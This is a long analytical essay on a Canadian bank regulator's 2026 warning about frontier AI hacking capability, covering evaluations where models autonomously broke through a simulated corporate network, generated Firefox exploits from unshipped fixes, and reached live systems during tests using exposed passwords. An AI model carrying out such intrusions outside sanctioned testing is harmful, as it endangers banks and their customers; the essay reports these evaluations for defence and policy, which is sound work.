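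Much of Quinn's objection does not apply to Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute had left a weak route in the earlier networks for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger controls and no planted route, so the two OpenAI models had to find their own way through, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

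They did it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

The result has limits of its own, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

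- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no login credentials.
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users.
- The institute tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

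Despite the setup error, the test still covers a common situation for a bank, because an attacker who has tricked one employee into running a malicious file also starts from inside. It is weaker evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside, and the institute plans to test the two starting points separately. The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation, because large banks employ people to detect and remove intruders, and 15 hours is long enough for them to do so.

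*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, "Elite". By December, then, people could confirm the general trend without relying on Anthropic's claims, although outsiders had tested much less of what Anthropic said about Mythos in particular.

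One remaining doubt is whether an attacker who breaks into a bank's network could go on to harm the bank. The attacker would also have to stay hidden, get from the first machine to one that matters, and know enough about payments to steal money or stop transactions. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was presumably thinking of these barriers when he said in April that he was confident the country's institutions could withstand any threat from Mythos. Zero Energy did not test whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage.

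Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, though most of it is accidental. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached live systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, rather than by using the rare skills that made Mythos famous.

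### When attackers would get the same ability

In April the best argument against urgency was that criminals could not use Mythos. The question for OSFI was how long that would last.

Much of the answer depends on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests or close accounts, but it can't control a copy that someone has downloaded, and the user can train away the safeguards. Before OSFI's email, Lyptus Research had estimated that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

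Later estimates of how far open-weight models trailed the frontier were similar. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 16 October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put it at 6 to 7 months, based on the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June, Uren (2026) argued on the website Lawfare that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot.

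If open-weight models trail by the estimated six to seven months, one roughly as strong as Mythos, which was announced on 7 April, would have appeared between early October and early November. Criminals could then have downloaded it about half a year after OSFI's warning. This is a rough guide, because the estimate compares overall scores, and a model can match another on average but fail at the particular tasks that a bank should worry about. If the same lag holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, an open-weight equivalent would arrive around May or June 2027.

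Attackers' behaviour changed more slowly than the technology. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the large number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

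Three weeks after Horne's warning, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency saw attackers combining cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with software written for legitimate security testing (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This supports OSFI's assumption that attackers would adopt AI.

However, the same post complicates the rest of OSFI's argument. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers used was new and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked, though AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. Exploitation of new flaws could stay flat in early November while AI-assisted attacks increased because the attackers were mostly going after old problems that organisations had failed to fix. So far, then, AI has done more harm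 to organisations that neglect old flaws than to banks that take 20 days to install a new patch.

### From a published fix to a working exploit

Epoch AI published the most direct measurement of the time that OSFI was worried about on 29 October, six months after OSFI's email. Firefox is open source, so its developers can publish the code for a fix before users receive the update that contains it, and anyone who reads that code can see what was wrong. Epoch AI gave published but unshipped fixes to the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

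In these cases an attacker could have had an exploit before users had a patch, so even users who installed the update immediately would have been exposed for a while. Researchers ran the experiment on one product, so it shows how quickly an attacker could work but not how quickly attackers generally do. It is also more relevant to open-source software, which banks use heavily, than to products whose makers reveal a fix only when they ship it.

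The PHP emergency that same month was a test under real conditions. PHP is a programming language behind some 70% of websites. On 21 October, its maintainers released urgent patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did.

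Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers had already come across the flaws, which were more than a decade old, in 2024. The flaws were worrying but seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, likewise reports that a small group of maintainers already knew of the problem. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to develop working exploits. AI's main contribution was therefore to make dismissed flaws dangerous. The PHP case suggests that some of banks' decisions to postpone fixing low-ranked flaws are out of date.

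*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon traced the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after the patches were released. Even the fastest team had no patch to install during those four days. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported on 22 October that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempted break-ins, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. (BSI is Germany's cyber security agency.) Experts said that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. The security company Sophos announced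 a successful attack and then retracted the report.

The US cyber security agency CISA confirmed the exploitation of PHP2Shell in an advisory on Monday 26 October. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear, and the feared mass exploitation had not happened, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By 29 October the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that another company, Dream, alleged that a Chinese group had breached servers affiliated with the US government. Dream said the PHP flaws had not been enough for full control, so the attacker chained them with a flaw in Linux.

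The emergency response may have prevented a disaster, or the danger may have been smaller than it looked. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the security industry had overreacted, while Whittaker thinks the world largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Both explanations are probably partly right, since the exploits were unreliable and a great many organisations patched or shielded their servers within days. It is also unclear how many of the attackers used AI themselves.

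### Whether banks are too slow

OSFI's claim about banks had the least public evidence behind it in April, and it still does. The bulletin gives no figures for how long institutions take to install patches. The closest thing to a measurement at the time was a late-2025 review by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, of the industries it supervises. APRA published the findings on 30 April. It found that information security practices were struggling to keep up with the pace of change, according to techpartner.news' *APRA warns super funds about AI-related risk management and governance*. The review predates Mythos, so any weaknesses APRA found existed before attackers had anything like it. It also covered Australian institutions, and Canadian ones may be better or worse.

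The PHP dates give some idea of the mismatch. A bank on the illustrative monthly routine, with five days of testing, would have installed the 21 October patch between 26 October and 25 November. CISA's advisory came out on 26 October, and US federal agencies had until 29 October to install the fix. No bank would knowingly leave a flaw this famous to its normal schedule. Flaws that get no publicity are a harder problem, and their number is growing. Horne said that big technology companies were now fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. That is over 30 a day in one piece of software, and a bank can't treat each one as an emergency.

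After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, saying in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC wants IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch in hours. OSFI had set no such target for patching time in April.

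Banks can also respond to a dangerous flaw by switching systems off. Constantin reported that some Japanese banks went offline during the PHP scare in October. The shutdowns, which left customers without access to services, were presumably a precaution, since officials in Japan had seen no successful attack.

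## How the email became public in July 2026

OSFI sent its 29 April email to executives. The email became public almost eleven weeks later because Reuters had requested documents from OSFI under the Access to Information Act, the federal law that gives people a right to see government records.

### From the request to the news report

A request under the Act ordinarily covers records that exist when the institution receives it, so Reuters probably filed after 29 April. Reuters put questions to OSFI in the week of 6 July. OSFI posted its July bulletin, on generative and agentic AI, on Monday 13 July. The Reuters story by Balu came out the same day and mentioned the posting. The News International's summary of the story, *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), is timestamped 1:08 a.m. on 14 July in Pakistan, which was 4:08 p.m. on 13 July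 in Ottawa.

The Next Web described the connection between the questions and the posting as obvious, writing that "the sequencing is not subtle." OSFI certainly had a motive, because a story about a redacted email was on the way and a new bulletin gave it some advice on AI that anyone could read.

Although OSFI posted the bulletin after the questions, it probably already had the text nearly ready, in which case the questions at most brought the date forward. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has six parts, mostly about institutions' own use of AI, and refers to principles throughout OSFI's guidelines. OSFI also has to publish in English and French, and its staff could hardly have written, approved and translated the bulletin in a week. The bulletin names no AI model, which would be odd in a reply to questions about Mythos. OSFI's internal messages from early July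 might settle the matter, and anyone with a right of access could ask for them.

### How the Access to Information Act works

Canadian citizens and permanent residents can use the Act, and a 1989 order extended the right to every other person and company present in Canada. A foreign news agency can therefore make requests through its Canadian staff. A request costs $5, and the requester does not have to give a reason.

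OSFI has 30 days to answer. It can take longer if the request covers many records, or if OSFI needs to consult other bodies or notify a company whose information is involved. The law treats a missed deadline as a refusal. If Reuters filed on the first possible day and had the email when it sent its questions, OSFI took at most about ten weeks.

Section 25 requires an institution to release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the protected parts, which is why Reuters received a partly redacted email instead of a refusal.

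The Act requires institutions to withhold some kinds of information and leaves others to their discretion. Four sections could plausibly cover parts of an email like OSFI's:

| Section | What it protects | OSFI's duty | Fit with a general warning to banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Information that could help someone commit an offence, such as weaknesses in particular computer systems or methods of protecting them | May withhold | Good for specific weaknesses, poor for general advice |
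| 20 | Trade secrets, and confidential business or technical information from an outside company | Must withhold, with limited exceptions | Good only if OSFI repeated what a company had told it |
| 21 | Advice developed by or for government, and accounts of its internal deliberations, for 20 years | May withhold | Doubtful, because OSFI had already sent the advice outside government |
| 24 | Information that certain other laws keep confidential | Must withhold | Depends on whether one of those laws covers the text |

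The relevant part of section 16 here is the one on offences, though the section also covers law enforcement. If OSFI had written that several banks were running an unsupported version of a payments program, an attacker could use that information, and OSFI would have a strong case for withholding it. A recommendation to test patches faster would help an attacker very little.

Section 21 is harder to apply because it is meant to let officials advise each other and their ministers frankly, and OSFI addressed this advice to private companies. A literal reading might still cover the email's recommendations, since OSFI developed them.

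Section 24 relies on a list of other statutes in a schedule to the Act, which Parliament occasionally expands. BLG's *Federal Financial Institutions Legislative and Regulatory Reporter* (2026), a Canadian law firm's monthly digest, reports a 6 May bill that would extend the list to cover confidential information obtained under the Retail Payment Activities Act. The Bank of Canada supervises payment companies under that law, so the change would not protect an ordinary OSFI message to banks.

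The redactions may also have more mundane explanations. Section 19 protects personal information, so some of the black boxes may hide only recipients' names and email addresses. The Act does not apply to published material, and section 26 lets an institution withhold material it expects to publish within 90 days of the request. OSFI could therefore have removed the text of a bulletin because it was already public or soon would be.

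Reuters reported that OSFI had redacted the contents under "some sections" of the Act, but did not say which. Reuters presumably knows, because an institution that refuses access must normally tell the requester which provision it relies on.

A requester who thinks an institution has withheld too much can complain to the Information Commissioner within 60 days. The commissioner is independent of the government, can examine the unredacted record, and has been able to order its release since 2019. After the investigation, the requester can take the case to the Federal Court. Reuters could have used this process to challenge the redactions, but that would have taken far longer than publishing what it had.

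### When the April bulletin appeared online

The Next Web wrote on 14 July that OSFI's recommendations remained "partly hidden". OSFI's April bulletin closely matches the released sentences of the email, so whether The Next Web was right depends largely on whether OSFI had already posted the bulletin on its website. No available source gives the posting date.

The bulletin's page is dated "April 2026", but OSFI may have posted it later. OSFI must have finished the text after 19 April, because the reading list includes an FS-ISAC notice from that day. An undated list of OSFI's recent postings, which appears to run to about 27 April, does not include the bulletin. This is consistent with OSFI posting it on 29 April, the date of the email, or later.

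The law firm BLG's April digest listed three OSFI items, on the approval of new institutions, insurers' accounting and the annual risk outlook, but no bulletin on frontier AI. Its May and June digests did not list the bulletin either. BLG leaves out purely technical and administrative changes, so it may have considered the bulletin too minor. But the April digest included something as minor as a Bank of Canada email reminding payment companies to file their annual reports, and the June digest included an international consultation on how financial firms should adopt AI. A public OSFI bulletin on AI and cyber risk would have suited the same readers.

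The July bulletin contains another hint that the April bulletin was not public. OSFI wrote that "earlier this year, we raised awareness of risks associated with frontier AI models", but did not say whether it had done so publicly. The July bulletin's related links also leave out the April bulletin, which would have been natural to include if readers could open it. The omission might be an oversight.

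The evidence slightly favours the view that the April bulletin was not public when Reuters published its story. This evidence is weak because it consists only of places where the bulletin might have appeared but did not. If OSFI posted the bulletin in late April, most of the advice was already public, and The Next Web was wrong about how much remained secret. If OSFI posted it after 13 July, the press was right at the time, and people who now see "April 2026" on the page could easily think that OSFI warned the public three months earlier than it did. A dated copy in a web archive could settle the question.

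OSFI's descriptions of its technology risk bulletins do not make clear whether it sends them privately, posts them online or does both. OSFI's standing page about the bulletins calls them "supervisory communications". The *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*, by OSFI and the federal consumer agency for financial services (FCAC), says that OSFI issued an earlier bulletin, on preparing for quantum computers, "to financial institutions" in April 2024.

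### Whether OSFI should have warned in public

Bank supervisors have good reason to keep many of their messages private, because they depend on banks to admit their problems. A bank that takes six weeks to patch its payment system should tell OSFI, but it will be less candid if what it says might end up in a newspaper. Canada's OSFI Act therefore makes information about a supervised institution's business confidential.

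Publicity could also help attackers. If OSFI announced that certain banks patched on the first weekend of each month, criminals would know when those banks were most exposed. Customers who read that the regulator is worried about banks' computer systems might also mistake a general warning for a sign that their own bank is in trouble.

None of these arguments applies strongly to the April bulletin. OSFI wrote it for the whole industry and included no information about any particular bank. Attackers already know that companies patch on fixed schedules, and most of the defences the bulletin recommends are in guidelines on OSFI's website. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its own advice on frontier AI the same month. The case for secrecy would be stronger if the redacted part of the email contained something more specific, such as the findings of a review of banks' defences.

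Publishing the email would benefit institutions that OSFI does not supervise. Provinces supervise most credit unions, and the Bank of Canada supervises many payment companies. These institutions presumably did not receive the email, but they run much the same kinds of software as the banks. Software suppliers would also benefit. OSFI wanted institutions to install patches faster and more often, which is easier if suppliers know their customers will ask for this.

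Even executives who received the email might not have passed it to their boards. Deloitte, which advises on such risks, writes that boards of mid-sized financial institutions are watching how large banks respond and how regulators' expectations develop. A public bulletin would let directors compare the regulator's suggestions with management's plans without relying on a summary from the executives responsible for those plans.

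The technical advice is less useful to customers, but they could still benefit from knowing that banks may need more maintenance outages and that unexpected messages from their bank deserve more suspicion than before.

Secrecy also limited accountability. OSFI's measures were voluntary, so a bank could read the email and do nothing. While the text was secret, journalists and members of Parliament could not ask a bank why it ignored a particular suggestion, or judge whether OSFI acted too late or asked for too little. The access request made some of this scrutiny possible, but by then most of the period in which Mythos was unavailable to the public had passed.

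By contrast, the ESRB, the EU board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, issued a warning about the cyber risks of frontier AI on 25 June and made it public. Under the regulation that created the board, its members decide case by case whether to publish a warning, so they can keep a more sensitive one private.

OSFI could have done something similar by emailing any sensitive details to institutions and publishing the general advice on the same day. Judging by the April bulletin, this would have had very little downside. OSFI addressed the subject openly later in the year. OSFI's *Save the date* (2026) advertised an industry session on frontier AI threats with the head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and OSFI (2026) described its 8 October risk update as "focused on frontier AI".

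### "Technology-neutral", with one product named

OSFI told Reuters in July that it takes a "technology‑neutral, risk‑focused approach" to new technologies, including advanced models such as Mythos. The Next Web found this hard to reconcile with the email. It wrote that regulators usually refer to "emerging technologies" and leave readers to guess which company they mean, whereas OSFI had stated its neutrality "in a document that names a specific technology from a specific company twice".

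That description treats two documents as one. OSFI made the statement about neutrality in its July reply to Reuters, not in the April email. Mythos appears once in the released part of the email and once in the quoted reply. The objection still holds, because OSFI did single out one company's model when it warned the banks.

OSFI used Mythos only as an example in both the email and the April bulletin, and none of the bulletin's measures depends on the model. A bank that keeps a good inventory and patches quickly is better protected against Mythos, a rival model or a skilled human attacker. Regulators normally call a rule technology-neutral when it sets the result a firm must achieve and applies regardless of the tools the firm or its attackers use. OSFI was neutral by that standard because it applied guidelines that predate Mythos and created no special duty for banks that used Anthropic's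 products.

Naming Mythos also had practical advantages in April. Bank executives and ministers were already discussing the model, and the AI Security Institute had just tested it, so a security chief who doubted the warning could look up the results. Banks receive many notices about AI, and one that mentioned only "advanced artificial intelligence models" would have been easier to ignore.

Using one company's model as the example also had drawbacks. It gave some official weight to the company's claims about the model, even though OSFI also cited an independent evaluation. It could also have led banks to see Mythos itself as the threat and relax because criminals could not get access to it, yet the institute reported similar results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the day after the email.

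OSFI avoided this problem in its July bulletin by naming no model. McCarthy Tétrault said the bulletin's description of advanced models would "almost certainly" include Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, and perhaps open-weight models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The firm also warned that "frontier" is an imprecise category, because last year's best models remain powerful after newer ones overtake them. A bank therefore gains little from tracking which model is currently strongest. The objection to naming Mythos is a fair criticism of how OSFI presented the warning, but it does not show that OSFI regulated one product differently from others.

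### Two reporting errors

Some secondary accounts of the warning contain mistakes. The more serious is in the database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The summary in its entry *Canadian Regulator Warns Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Threats and Phishing Attacks* alleges that attackers used "Claude's Mythos persona" to write convincing emails, causing Canadian banks losses "in the tens of millions of dollars".

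A few lines later, the same entry contradicts this, classifying the event as a hazard and not an incident because "no actual cyberattack or harm has been reported". The page labels both passages as AI-generated, so the second passage's more careful tone doesn't make it more trustworthy, but it does agree with the published record. Reuters described a warning about risk, with no attack or losses, and neither OSFI bulletin mentions any theft from a Canadian bank using Mythos.

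It is unclear where the figure came from. The mention of phishing may be a garbled reference to the July bulletin, in which OSFI listed "automated phishing" among the general threats from AI. The OECD page cautions readers not to report its contents as the official views of the organisation or its members. But anyone who copied only the summary into a list of AI-related crimes would still record an event for which there is no evidence.

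The other error is McCarthy Tétrault's statement, in its post on the July bulletin, that OSFI published cyber security guidance on frontier AI (ITSAP.10.050) in May 2026. The document is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence*. OSFI credits it to the centre in the April bulletin's reading list and gives its date as April.

The mix-up affects McCarthy Tétrault's advice. The law firm compares the July bulletin with the "Frontier AI Guidance" throughout, as if OSFI had written both. For example, it quotes a recommendation to "set limits on what automated systems can do independently". Those words are the centre's, though OSFI made a similar suggestion in its April bulletin. A compliance officer relying on the post could cite the wrong agency to the board and never learn that OSFI had a separate frontier AI bulletin.

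## What Canada's banks did, and who could use the model

When reporters asked Canadian banks in July whether they had Mythos, none would say, according to The Next Web. Several referred the question to the Canadian Bankers Association, which replied that banks had invested heavily in protecting the financial system and were complying with OSFI's requirements on managing cyber risk and reporting incidents. The Next Web called this "a sentence that answers a different question". The association could have said the same thing in March, before Anthropic announced the model, so the reply doesn't show what banks changed afterwards.

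Bruce Ross, who heads the AI group at Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), had said more in a June interview. He said Mythos marked a shift in cyberattacks and that organisations had to respond quickly because attack methods can emerge as soon as someone finds a flaw. In the Reuters text that GDN Online carried, he said "we're (the industry)" dealing with it by "building our own AI defences". The Next Web dropped the bracketed words, which makes Ross seem to speak for RBC alone. In both versions, building "our own AI defences" could mean training a model, writing security software around a rented one, or setting up a purchased product.

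The Next Web objected that this defence was "more of the thing causing the problem". That is a weak argument against it, since a tool that finds flaws helps whoever uses it first, and OSFI had advised banks to use AI for defence. The objection is stronger on cost. In early December, PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reported that banks were increasingly frustrated at having to pay AI companies for protection against AI. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists".

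### The December earnings calls

The chief executives of four of Canada's six largest banks discussed cyber threats when the banks reported their fourth-quarter results, according to Chouiekh (2026), in *Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada's biggest banks*. Scott Thomson of Scotiabank called cyber security "the No. 1 risk that we think about around this table" (BNN Bloomberg, *Big Five banks leaning into AI while reporting higher Q4 profits*, 2026).

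According to Scotiabank figures reported by Chouiekh, the bank's technology budget for fiscal 2027 is just under $6 billion, and 10 to 15 per cent of it will go to cyber security and preparedness. That is roughly $600 million to $900 million.

Thomson said cyber spending was growing faster than the overall technology budget, but Scotiabank's range is too wide to show how much faster. If, for example, cyber security took 12% of the technology budget last year and the whole budget then grew by 5%, a 10% increase in cyber spending would raise its share to 12.6%, and a 20% increase would raise it to 13.7%. Both results are well within the range.

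The other banks gave outsiders less to check:

| Bank | What it said or did | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scotiabank | Plans roughly $600 million to $900 million for cyber security and preparedness | A budget range, but not what the money achieves |
| RBC | Is auditing its service providers more, and using advanced AI models to detect and fix security breaches | Two activities, with no number of audits or repairs |
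| CIBC | Included cyber costs in its forecast of mid-single-digit growth in expenses | Total expenses only; the chief financial officer declined to give a cyber figure |
| National Bank | Named cyber security as a top priority | Nothing specific |

If CIBC's total expenses grow by about 5%, as it forecasts, its cyber costs can grow much faster only if they are a small part of the total or the bank saves money elsewhere. CIBC may also have had a security reason for withholding the figure, though Scotiabank evidently thought a range was safe to publish.

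RBC's supplier audits address a weakness that its own engineers can't fix. The bank's chief executive, Dave McKay, spoke of vulnerabilities from external partners. Thomson was worried about "operators outside of the regulatory perimeter", meaning financial companies that bank regulators do not supervise. An audit can reveal, for example, that a supplier takes six weeks to install an urgent fix. RBC can then press the supplier to work faster, limit its connection to the bank or look for a replacement.

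In the remarks that BNN Bloomberg reported, Bank of Montreal (BMO) and TD, the other two of the big six, talked about AI mainly as a way to improve service and cut costs. RBC also plans "agentic personal advisers", AI programs that would anticipate what customers need and make them offers. The bank would also have to secure each of these programs.

Some banks had taken a more visible step in October, when they moved to block third-party AI agents from online banking, as BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reported. These agents are programs that act for a customer, for example by logging in to pay a bill. Blocking them addresses a different danger from the one in OSFI's email, because it does not help a bank patch its servers faster.

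### Whether OSFI's email caused the spending

Before OSFI wrote to them, bank executives already had reasons to spend more on security. They had met regulators about Mythos on 10 April. The next day, iPhone in Canada's *Why Canadian Bank CEOs Are Worried About Anthropic's New Mythos AI* (2026) described the heads of the big banks as worried. On 11 May, S&P Global (2026) wrote that the model itself was forcing banks to tighten their defences. OSFI's email and the banks' budgets could therefore both be responses to Mythos.

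The December figures also came seven months after the email. By then banks had faced the PHP emergency, and in the week of the earnings calls American technology companies urged organisations to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. Thomson attributed the priority to "the environment", which could cover all of this. RBC's audits fit OSFI's April advice to watch how suppliers cope with faster repairs, but OSFI's guideline on outside suppliers is older than Mythos.

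To show that the email mattered, a researcher would need a bank's plans from before and after 29 April, or an internal funding request that cited OSFI's advice. Comparing the banks with institutions that did not receive the email, such as provincially supervised credit unions, would help a little, but credit unions are much smaller than the big banks and might have spent differently anyway.

Spending figures might also fail to show a real effect. A bank that read the bulletin and moved from monthly to weekly patching might need only some extra staff time, which would be too small to notice in a technology budget of billions. Another bank could spend $100 million on security products without changing its patching schedule. The time between a vendor releasing a patch and the bank installing it would be a better measure, but neither Chouiekh nor BNN Bloomberg reports a bank disclosing it.

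### Who in Canada had Mythos

American banks got the model first. JPMorganChase had it through Project Glasswing, and a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also been in the programme from the start, according to Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told analysts in April that "we are permissioned on Claude Mythos Preview", but did not explain how the bank used it.

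Stockwatch's summary *Globe says RBC, rivals should seek access to Mythos* (2026) reports that on 14 April the Globe and Mail columnist Andrew Willis urged RBC and its rivals to seek access to Mythos. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) reported that by late April Anthropic was planning to extend access to European and British banks.

The first confirmed Canadian user was the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the federal government's Communications Security Establishment. On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 participants to about 200, and Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced that the centre was among them. The centre joined eight weeks after the launch partners and almost five weeks after OSFI's email warning banks about Mythos.

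Solomon would not name any Canadian companies with access, according to Reevely and Osman (2026), in *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*. Anthropic did not name any either. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the new participants worked in industries such as health care, power, water, communications and hardware. That list does not mention banks, but it gives only examples, so banks could be among the participants.

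Ten days later the US export controls led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It at first restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and said it was still working with the US government on adding partners at home and abroad. *Canadians can once again access Anthropic's Fable after US lifts ban* (Riehl, 2026) reported on 2 July that the technology news site BetaKit had asked Anthropic and the Cyber Centre whether Canadian organisations had Mythos again. The question is complicated because the centre joined the programme when it offered the older Mythos Preview, and the controls named only the two newer models. Reuters reported in July that the government "has said it has access", which may refer only to Solomon's announcement in June.

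Later releases made it less important who had Mythos. From 1 July any Canadian bank could use Fable 5, and from October its security staff could apply to Anthropic's expanded verification programme, a way to request access that had not existed in April. RBC said in December that it used "advanced AI models" for security, but Chouiekh's account did not name them. They could include Mythos, a competitor's model or a model RBC built itself.

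### What access is worth

Banks write some of their own software, and no vendor will issue patches for it. For example, a mortgage system that a bank's engineers built 20 years ago might contain a flaw nobody has noticed. A bank with Mythos can have the model read the code, find the flaw and show how an attacker would exploit it. The engineers can then fix it before anyone outside knows it exists. The bank also has an advantage over an attacker with the same model, because outsiders usually don't have the source code, the human-readable text of the program.

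A bank without such a model has to wait for the vendor or an outside researcher to find a flaw in the software it buys, and then for the vendor to issue a patch. With the model, it might find the flaw first, report it and shield the affected system in the meantime. The wait may be shorter than it used to be. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Global News, and their repairs also reach customers who have never used Mythos. Those customers then have more patches to test and install.

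Access also creates work for staff, who have to check whether each flaw the model reports is real, decide which ones matter and repair them without breaking something else. Stockwatch (2026) quoted David Shipley, who runs the Canadian security company Beauceron Security, as saying in April, "We can't patch our way out of this." A bank that finds 500 flaws and can repair 50 a month needs ten months to clear the list, even if the model finds nothing more. Such a bank might benefit more from extra engineers than from a stronger model.

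The Cyber Centre's access could help banks indirectly. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* reports that Solomon said the access would help the country's defenders test systems and protect critical infrastructure and institutions. If the centre found a flaw in a widely used database program, it could tell the vendor and warn the banks. Its parent agency and the banks already belong to the Bank of Canada's resiliency group. But the centre could search the imaginary bank's mortgage code only if the bank provided it.

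The case against giving every bank the model is reasonable. Each new participant adds employees who might misuse it and accounts that criminals might steal, and a thief with a tester's password could use the model to write exploits. Solomon defended the restricted release in April as "the responsible path" because it gave defenders a head start. But that argument supports favouring defenders over the public, and large banks are defenders. Canada's big banks are closely supervised and already protect valuable systems, so they seem better candidates than most.

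Banks might also be able to use other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests by 30 April, and Anthropic said that less capable models could find the flaws behind the Fable 5 suspension. Anthropic's finding covers only a handful of flaws, and it suited the company's case for ending the controls. Still, a bank without Mythos in May could have made a good start with the models available to it. Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which runs the .ca web addresses, told BetaKit that Mythos might be more clever marketing than technological revolution, but he thought it still showed how vulnerable Canada is without AI capacity of its own.

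### Carney's comparison with 2008

Prime Minister Mark Carney raised that worry after the June suspension. On 14 June, during a visit to Ireland, he told reporters that what had happened to Mythos and Fable "can happen with over-reliance on certain models". Carney, a former governor of both the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis and the links between banks that the crisis had exposed. "We have similar things in terms of model risk," he said, according to *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (Platt and Seal, 2026). The article paraphrases most of the comparison, so it is hard to know how far Carney meant to take it.

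The Next Web wrote that OSFI's email suggested regulators had "stopped treating it as a metaphor". But OSFI sent the email more than six weeks before Carney spoke, and the released sentences are about how little time banks have to reduce risks. They don't mention what happens if a bank loses a model it relies on.

The comparison best illustrates the risk of shared dependence. Before 2008, many banks held similar investments tied to American home loans. Each bank could believe it was safe, but when the loans went bad, many of them lost money at the same time. If most banks came to use one AI model to watch for intruders, an outage or a government order could likewise weaken all their defences on the same day.

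They would also miss the same flaws as the model. If a model misses 10% of flaws, a bank that adds a second model with the same miss rate would miss 1% if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, and still 10% if both miss the same flaws. For models trained on much of the same public code, the figure is probably somewhere in between. This supports Carney's call for redundancy and diversity, but buying from two companies may add less protection than it appears to.

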